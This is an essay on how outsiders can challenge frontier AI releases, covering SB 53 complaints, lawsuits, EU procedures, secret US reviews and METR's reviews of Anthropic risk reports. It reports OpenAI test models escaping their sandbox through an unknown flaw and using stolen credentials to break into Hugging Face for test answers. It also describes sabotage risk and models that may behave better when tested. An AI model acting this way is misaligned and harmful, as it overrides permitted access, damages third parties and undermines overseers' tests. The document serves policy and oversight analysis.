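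The Midas Project has the better argument about the text, because the safeguards column contains no condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out in 2025, had already identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggered the extra safeguards. OpenAI's reading does fit the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to sabotage the company. But the framework already lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, the document in which it assesses whether its protections are good enough, so OpenAI could have written the report and made the claim there. It conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which didn't work in real time, would not have been adequate for such a report.

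Whether the model lacked autonomy is harder to settle. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for working autonomously. According to the system card, US government testers also saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. This still falls short of OpenAI's definition, under which the model would have to carry out something like an entire serious cyberattack without direction, tricking people if necessary. But OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, yet assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy properly.

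The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. No outcome had become public by early December. Investigators have good reasons to keep quiet, such as sparing a company publicity about accusations that may be wrong. But as a result, the Midas Project cannot tell whether the office investigated its complaint, rejected it or never considered it.

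Even a successful complaint might not have removed GPT-5.3-Codex from the market. The model was already out, SB 53 provides for fines, and the disputed safeguards covered use inside OpenAI. The company could have restricted its own staff's use and kept selling the model.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company picks its own safety plan and can change it, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach but includes practices that go beyond the law. Anyone who now accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may therefore first have to prove that the promise was legally binding.

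### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, because they had inferred that the model-hosting site might have the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

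SB 53 did not cover the breakout during OpenAI's safety test. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but according to KQED, this applies only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts that also didn't trigger the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

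State attorneys general can also enforce general business laws, so they didn't have to wait for a better AI law. On 3 August, 15 of them wrote to Sam Altman, arguing that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve evidence and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

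The evidence the states wanted kept included any concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. If a security researcher had warned OpenAI that its sandbox was weak, the states could later use that warning to show that the company knew about the problem. An outsider's written objection can therefore matter long after a company has ignored it.

The request to stop testing is harder to assess. Only a court could have forced OpenAI to comply, and without such tests the company would know less about how well a model can hack when deciding whether to release it. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and was working on a new Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The letter may have contributed,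 but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency to the Hugging Face incident, rapid progress in the company's research and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the hack, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company on 16 November 2026. The suit followed the Hugging Face incident, and no public information connects it to the Midas Project's complaint nine months earlier.

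International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let AI agents into other organisations' systems without permission. These allegedly included Australian government websites, from which OpenAI's models took non-public data in June. The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

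Bonta called the Hugging Face hack only one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of those incidents were cyberattacks on other organisations, but they make it harder for the company to describe the July hack as a freak accident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier signs that agents were escaping.

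The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay a fine of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers that way.

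OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. His complaint about being singled out is a good argument for rules that apply to the whole industry, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

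Outsiders can contribute to the case by sending evidence to Bonta's office, which encouraged anyone with relevant information to get in touch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A researcher with good evidence could do more this way than by publishing an open letter, because the state has lawyers and can demand documents. But she would have no control over the case, and the state could settle on terms she thought too weak. Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, even though the office had subpoenaed the company. An outsider without subpoena power is unlikely to get more answers.

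The lawsuit concerns how OpenAI develops and tests models, so it isn't a request to block a particular release. It could still delay a release if the judge required new safeguards before OpenAI tested its next model.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, partly over alleged harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Eight other states sued in October to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

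### Four nonprofits ask a court for a freeze

Outsiders have also sued AI companies without waiting for the state to act. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an immediate order banning the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their current best, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

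The nonprofits rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta. Unlike him, they are private parties, so they have standing to sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. In Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that AI threatens. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna, but the organisation must have spent the money on its existing mission, not on preparing the lawsuit.

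A hospital that had paid to repair its network after an AI-assisted attack could probably show a loss more easily, but it would also have to link the attack to the developer's conduct, and the harm would already have happened. If the hospital security chief spent money preparing for a model that wasn't out yet, the developer could argue that she had chosen to spend it.

The nonprofits' best evidence comes from the companies. The nonprofits quote executives on the chance that AI destroys civilisation, and Anthropic's warning to investors that even the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. They also cite the July hack and a California law that stops developers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A judge could easily find that the risks are serious.

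It is much harder to show that a total freeze is the right remedy. The five companies have different safety records, and an order this broad would treat them alike. The order would also be hard to apply. If a new model were much better than the old one at biology but worse at hacking, the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". The order could even keep a safer model off the market, such as one that followed instructions more reliably than the model it replaced. A narrower request, such as a ban on releasing models that had failed a particular test, would leave the court less to decide. But outsiders often don't know which tests a model failed until the company releases it.

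### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The broadest complaint procedure in the EU's AI Act is poorly suited to objections about powerful models. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, usually a national body that checks whether products are legal. The authority must take the complaint into account when it carries out its checks, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the duties specific to developers of general-purpose models, so a national authority may have no power to act on a complaint that a developer's risk assessment was inadequate. A complaint about a product such as ChatGPT, which a company builds on its own model, may get further because the AI Office can also supervise such products.

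Article 89 gives a clearer right to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems using a general-purpose model. They can complain about the model's developer, but they must set out the facts, the rules they think the developer broke and their reasons. A company that sells hospital software built on Gemini could complain this way, but a hospital that only buys the software could not. The hospital's best option would be to persuade its supplier to complain, but the supplier might not want to antagonize the company whose model it depends on.

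The third route is through a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office an alert under Article 90. Outsiders are free to send the panel evidence, but they can't require it to act.

The Commission has powers that SB 53 lacks. It can demand information, evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a complaint doesn't oblige the Commission to use these powers, and the developer doesn't have to delay a release while the Commission considers the complaint. No complaint or alert under these articles is known to have stopped a release, but the articles only began to apply in August 2026, so this is weak evidence of how well they will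 work.

### Public pressure over Gemini 2.5 Pro

People who have no legal way to challenge a release can still accuse the company of breaking a promise. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about their models' abilities and risks, and about any role outside bodies such as governments played in testing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a document summarising the model's safety tests, until about three weeks later. The letter called this a breach of the promise and asked Google to publish such information on time in future.

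Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It had earlier justified the missing model card by calling the March version experimental. That defence is weak because the public could already use the model, and people need safety information most when they are deciding whether to rely on something new. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company relied on its own interpretation of what it had promised.

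The letter didn't lead Google to withdraw the model, and Google had published the missing information months before the parliamentarians wrote. Earlier criticism from journalists and researchers may have led Google to publish it sooner, but the company may already have planned to do so once the experimental phase ended. Unlike other critics, members of Parliament can change the law, so a company may take 60 of them more seriously than it would take 60 researchers.

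This kind of pressure also depends on companies still making promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they came close to certain dangers. Critics can't accuse a company of breaking a promise it has already withdrawn, though they can object to the withdrawal.

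### The government's secret review

The US government has found a much more effective way to hold up a release. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

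On paper, this is much weaker than a drug regulator's approval. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, and it gives nobody enforceable rights against the government. But the government has gone further than the order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models, for which officials used an export control order, and a two-week period when only selected organisations could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* calls the result a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the officials who run it. It was written by a former White House official with links to OpenAI, which would benefit from faster approvals. Still, a developer's complaint that it doesn't know the rules is consistent with the White House's decision not to publish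 them.

There is a good case for some of the secrecy. A detailed description of the tests could show attackers which weaknesses the government is looking for, and developers might train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. Semafor says early access also gives the government a head start in attacking and defending computer networks, which it would want to keep private. Semafor also argues that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

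De Mooy accepts that the technical details should stay secret. But she points out that export control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review. It could also publish how many models it had reviewed, how long this took and what it decided, none of which would help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The argument that there is little to hide is a reason to publish the criteria, since unfinished criteria would benefit most from outside criticism.

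De Mooy proposes letting developers appeal decisions. Developers have the clearest interest in challenging a restriction, but no reason to object when the government allows the release of a dangerous model. A hospital might have a reason to object, but the order gives it no way to do so.

The order does tell the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered models. If her hospital were chosen, the hospital security chief could use such a model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had access to the model. That would meet part of the need behind her early-warning rule. About 100 organisations had access by early August, but the government had not published its criteria for granting it.

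## What would a working right to challenge a release need?

The complaints and lawsuits available in late 2026 don't give the hospital security chief a challenge right, meaning a right to have her objection heard by someone who can delay a release, put conditions on it or stop it. To create one, a legislature would have to decide who may object and on what grounds, what evidence they can see, how long they have, whether the release waits, who decides, who has to prove what, and what the decision-maker can order. These choices depend on each other, since a right to object would help her little if she had only a week to use it and the test results were secret.

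For decades, two US procedures have let outsiders object to risky technology. Nuclear regulators make it hard to get a hearing, while drug regulators accept petitions from anyone. The two procedures have had different problems.

### Hearings on nuclear licences

The Atomic Energy Act offers a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" by a reactor licence. A petitioner must first show standing, the legal test of who may bring a case, and then submit at least one specific objection, called a contention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires her to support it with facts or expert opinion and to show a genuine dispute with the company. The NRC narrowed the rules to prevent abuse, after criticism of its hearings in the years following the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

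A petitioner needs both standing and an admissible objection. In a *Memorandum and Order* (2007), a licensing board found that a man named Epstein had standing to oppose longer licences for two reactors in Pennsylvania, but it closed the case because none of his objections was admissible.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) reports that, over 20 years, the agency granted a hearing in 60% of the proceedings in which someone asked for one. The NRC has granted eight combined licences, which allow a company to build and run a large reactor, and four of them went through a full evidentiary hearing.

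It is much harder to tell how often the objections changed anything. The eight licences don't show this, because the NRC counted only licences it had granted. At the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, opponents got one objection about corrosion admitted, but the board then decided it had no merit. Other disputes end before a hearing because the parties resolve them, so a count of hearings would miss any objection that led a company to fix its plans.

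The delays are better documented. On average, petitioners have waited about three and a half months for a ruling on whether an objection is admissible. The NRC's model schedule then allows about nine months for the hearing phase, and real cases have taken substantially longer. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) lists contested hearings as one of several factors that affect how long licensing takes, along with the applicant's readiness. It attributes many of the longest steps to procedural choices that the NRC controls.

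One of those choices is to hold most hearings only after the NRC's staff have finished their review. In March 2026, the NRC proposed starting hearings as soon as a board admits an objection, and finishing most cases within 8 to 14 months. (Changes it announced in June did not apply to contested hearings, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026).) The March proposal would also let only lawyers represent organisations, because other representatives had often misunderstood the procedure. This might save time, but it would exclude residents' groups that couldn't afford a lawyer.

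Even under the old rules, the NRC estimates that a petitioner spends 1,950 hours on a case, about a year of full-time work for one person. This estimate is rough because the NRC had no data on petitioners and assumed they spend half as long as the company does.

### Citizen petitions about drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its citizen petition in the 1970s so that ordinary people could raise concerns about food, drugs and the agency's own rules, as *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) recounts. A petitioner can, for example, ask the FDA to re-examine a drug's safety.

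*Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Wander, 2012) reviewed every petition filed with the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Makers of brand-name drugs filed 68% of them, and more than three-quarters of these companies' petitions targeted cheaper generic versions. The FDA granted 19% of all petitions.

Petitions against pending generic drugs did even worse. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* reports that the FDA denied 92% of those filed between 2011 and 2015, and 98% of those filed close to an expiry date. A company may still gain from a petition it expects to lose, because the FDA may hold up the generic while preparing an answer. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites a study that found petitions delayed generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien by 1,225 days. Sanofi sold $3.1 billion worth of the brand-name drug in that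 time, or about $2.5 million a day. Sanofi would have made some of those sales anyway, but a petition costs very little by comparison.

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to answer petitions, to stop brand-name drug companies from using them to delay generics. It later cut the limit to 150 days. Brand-name companies' use of petitions kept rising, according to FDAnews' *FDAAA's Citizen Petition Reforms Failing to Stem Generic-Halting Hijinks*. A five-month deadline doesn't deter these companies because they profit from every day of delay.

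Competitors filed most of the petitions, so the low success rate is weak evidence about the quality of the public's objections. Competitors' heavy use of petitions is good evidence that a procedure open to everyone will attract whoever gains most from delay.

### Who may object, and to what?

It is fairly easy to say whose interests a reactor licence affects, because a reactor has neighbours, but a model available worldwide could harm almost anyone. A legislature could let everyone object, or only people who can point to a specific harm, or only approved organisations. Approved organisations would be easiest to manage, but whoever approved them could keep out awkward critics. Requiring objectors to point to a specific harm seems best for AI. The hospital security chief would qualify because she is responsible for a network that the model could help someone attack. If 300 hospitals raised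 the same point, the decision-maker could hear them together. Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to the same people or to the same degree.

The grounds for an objection could be narrow or broad. The narrowest is that the developer broke its own safety framework. This is relatively quick to check, but allowing only this objection would reward companies for promising little. The broadest is that the model's risks outweigh its benefits. Many people would most want to argue about this, but a few days of hearings are unlikely to settle it.

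A better ground for a challenge is that the evidence in the developer's risk report doesn't support its conclusion. Suppose the developer concludes that its safeguards will stop attacks on hospitals, but it tested them only on ordinary office networks. The security chief could object that hospitals also run old scanners and infusion pumps that they can't easily update. Unlike a general complaint that AI is moving too fast, this objection would meet the NRC's standard for a contention, because it rests on facts and the developer could dispute it.

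To make such an objection, she needs to see what the developer tested. She could work from the public report alone, or an expert acting for her could read the full results in confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has procedures that give potential parties access to some sensitive unclassified information. Her deadline should start on the day she gets the evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an NRC board allowed more time for hearing requests because security information had become unavailable.

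### Who decides, and does the release wait?

If filing an objection automatically stopped a release, AI companies would have the same incentive as Sanofi to use objections to delay competitors. But if objections could never delay a release, harm might occur before an objection was decided. One compromise is to delay a release only after someone independent finds that the objection deserves a hearing. The NRC can already let some changes to a reactor's licence take effect during a hearing if it finds that they involve no significant hazard.

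For AI, the case for waiting before a release is strongest for downloadable models, because the developer can't take them back once people have copies on their own computers. By contrast, Anthropic could cut off access to its models during the government's 19-day shutdown in June.

A committee of the company's board, a government agency, a court or a specialist panel could decide the challenge. The board committee knows the model best but answers to the company. An agency can hire experts, but a president may pressure it. A judge is more independent but probably knows less about AI. The NRC's licensing boards combine some of these strengths. Their three members have legal and technical expertise and some independence from the staff who reviewed the application. A similar panel for AI would need members who don't work for a developer and don't hope to work for one.

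The burden of proof matters most when one side has most of the evidence. If the security chief had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer could win by revealing nothing. Making the developer prove that the model is completely safe wouldn't work either, because no developer can do that. Instead, the rules could require her to show that there is a real dispute, and then require the developer to show that its tests support its claims.

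The panel would also need options other than a ban. It could tell the developer to repeat a test, limit hacking features to verified users, or give hospitals two weeks' notice. The notice requirement would apply the security chief's early-warning rule to a single model.

### What the AI proposals offer

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it is an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Independent evaluators would check developers and their models. According to Reuters, the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The deadline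 would cover only that report, so the assessment before it and the court case after it could both take much longer.

Only the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators, who would need no licence, would compete to offer the least demanding checks.

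Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, since the government had shut off its models in June without going to court first. But Hashim writes that the leaked text would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This could block lawsuits like the one the four nonprofits filed in November, and the draft offers outsiders nothing in return. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

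The main rival bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model without going to court first. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to a court. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the Hugging Face hack began in a test before any release. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

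The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, points out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or prevent a release that they think poses unacceptable risks. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to. The committee proposes a single AI regulator that could block a launch or order a product off the market, Mondaq reports. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need its approval before launch.

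| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | UK committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process? | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | The new regulator |
| On what ground? | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Imminent catastrophic risk, with similar thresholds | Unacceptable risk |
| Who decides? | A federal judge | The Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | The regulator |
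| Does the release wait? | Only if the judge orders it | Only if the Secretary orders it | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| How long can a halt last? | The judge suspends the model | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | The regulator can order withdrawal |

None of these proposals gives members of the public a right to have their objections to a release heard, and no other AI proposal is known to do so. The FRONTIER Act includes a confidential channel for a "member of the public" to report incidents, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, but the hearing it provides is for the developer. Outsiders would have more say over the rules, because the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires notice-and-comment rulemaking for the minimum standards that safety frameworks must meet.

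The UK proposal comes closest to a working right to challenge a release. The regulator would be the central contact for concerns about AI, and it could order remedies in individual cases without making people pay prohibitive costs. The public would also get a say on which uses to ban, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). But someone who raises a concern before a launch would still depend on the regulator to act on it. The proposal may also never be adopted. The deadline for the government's response passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

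### A three-week timetable

Suppose a country created a specialist panel and gave people who could point to a specific harm the right to challenge a developer's evidence. For one invented release, the process might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes its risk report and gives selected hospitals and other defenders early access |
| 7 | Objections are due |
| 10 | The panel decides which objections to hear |
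| 15 | The developer answers, and the objector's expert finishes reading the confidential results |
| 17 | The panel holds a closed hearing |
| 21 | The panel announces its decision and publishes its reasons |

The developer could release the model to everyone on day 7 if nobody objected, or on day 10 if the panel rejected every objection.

A panel that takes three weeks to rule could fall behind a developer's releases. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, about 16 days separate releases, so the next model would be ready before the panel had ruled on the last one. Handling four such cases one after another would take the panel 12 weeks. If it handled them in parallel, each model would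 come out up to three weeks later, but the gap between models would stay the same. A developer could avoid this delay by publishing its risk report three weeks before the planned release date, provided it had finished testing by then.

The number of cases would be a bigger problem. Five developers releasing models at that pace would produce more than 100 releases a year, while the NRC expects requests for hearings in about 15 proceedings a year. So the right would have to apply only to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones or that pose a new kind of severe risk. Developers would argue about which models qualify, so the panel would need to decide that too.

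Speed would also limit what the panel could find out. Even under its faster proposed rules, the NRC would take at least six weeks to rule on most objections and about three months for a typical hearing. In 21 days, an AI panel could check whether the developer ran the tests it described and whether those tests support its conclusions. It wouldn't have time to commission a new study of whether a model helps beginners make a pathogen. If the decision depended on such a study, the panel would have to choose between a temporary restriction and a longer delay.

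The first week would be hardest on the objector. Even if she needed only a tenth of the hours the NRC assumes for a nuclear case, she would need 195 hours, or about five people working full-time for the week. A single hospital is unlikely to manage this, but an association with staff ready to read each risk report might.

### Delay, secrecy and rivals

The main objection to a challenge right is that delay can also lead to deaths, because it keeps the model from people who would use it to fix security flaws. Staged release answers this well, because defenders get the model on day 0 and only the general release waits. But the developer might keep adding "selected users" until nearly everyone had access, so the law would have to cap their number. Staging also doesn't help patients or small businesses who would benefit from the model in other ways, or address competition from developers in countries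 without a challenge right. These drawbacks are acceptable for a model that might enable a major attack, but would be hard to justify for a slightly better chatbot.

Secrecy is harder to handle because some of the evidence would be too dangerous to discuss in public. In a closed hearing, the security chief's lawyer and expert could sign a confidentiality agreement, and the panel could publish its reasons without the technical details. She might then be unable to tell the other hospitals why she won or lost. Classified tests, such as the US government's tests of hacking ability, would require an expert with security clearance, who might not be allowed to tell her what the evidence was. Even so, she would have someone arguing her side, which she doesn't have in the government's secret reviews.

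Rivals would be tempted to abuse the process. A developer that delayed a competitor's best model by three weeks could win customers, and it could pay a friendly group to file the objection. The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline alone won't stop this, but other rules would help. The rules could require objectors to disclose who funds them. The panel could refuse to delay a release solely because a competitor objected. It could also copy the NRC's proposal that a late objection not count as pending until a board finds a good reason for the lateness. Under that proposal, filing a late objection could no longer delay a licence by itself.

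With these rules and the early screening on day 10, a rival with a weak case would gain three days. Banning competitors from the process entirely would be a mistake, though, because their engineers may be the first to notice a flaw in a safety test. They could send the panel their evidence and let someone else decide whether to object.

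## Can independent reviewers see the evidence and publish their disagreement?

A hearing on a release would work only if someone on the objector's side could read the developer's confidential test results. In late 2026, outsiders have no general right to read them, but developers invite a few organisations to do so. An independent reviewer is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims using information the public does not have. METR has done this for Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has published its disagreements with them.

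The hospital security chief can't assess the model adequately herself. She can't test it before its release. Afterwards, she can ask it to break into a copy of her own network, but if it refuses, she learns only that the safeguards blocked one request. The developer's testers can switch the safeguards off and measure how well the model hacks. They also know how the company trained it, what staff use it for and which tests went badly.

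A reviewer sees some of this on her behalf but doesn't work for her. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR has mostly examined whether a model might sabotage its developer's work or speed up AI research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that the company's August 2026 report left cyberattacks out of its core threats. The security chief would have learned little about attacks on hospitals from that report, however carefully METR checked it.

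### What Anthropic showed METR, and what it hid

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the team received the full text, including five passages hidden from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR and Anthropic talked in a shared chat channel.

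METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

- scope: what kind of material Anthropic hid, and how much;
- justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- balance: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency;
- materiality: whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

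METR's assessment was favorable to Anthropic. Anthropic had hidden four passages to protect intellectual property, although METR thought one of them was only commercially sensitive. It had hidden the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. In all five cases, METR thought that publication would do Anthropic some harm and the public would learn little about the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. The hidden material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

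The criteria only cover passages that Anthropic redacted from its report. METR also learned things in private messages that had never been in the report, and it did not judge whether Anthropic should have included them. In one example that METR published, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A developer that wants to hide something can leave it out of the report from the start, and then there is no redaction to judge.

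### Two versions of one review

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the risk report and returned it on 3 March, and METR reviewed it again. METR then published both reviews, so anyone can compare them.

METR's second version omits two "significant" issues, six "minor" ones, and one that private correspondence had mostly settled. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. One of the two significant issues concerned Anthropic's argument that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. The argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, and METR objected that such goals could also arise in other stages of training. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on that claim.

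METR's two main objections remained. It thought Opus 4.6 might behave better when it noticed that someone was testing it, which would make the tests less reassuring. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

This is good evidence that a reviewer can change a document. METR's readers can see each objection and whether it remained after the revision, while participants in the EU's Code of Practice could only guess which of their comments had mattered. The review didn't affect the release, because Opus 4.6 was already on sale. METR counted the uneventful weeks since the model's release as evidence, and wrote that it would have been less confident without them.

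METR recommends reading the earlier version of its review, because that version judges the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise hand in a careless draft, let the reviewer find the mistakes, and then cite a nearly clean final review.

### An acceptable conclusion on weak evidence

The next review, which was harsher, covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

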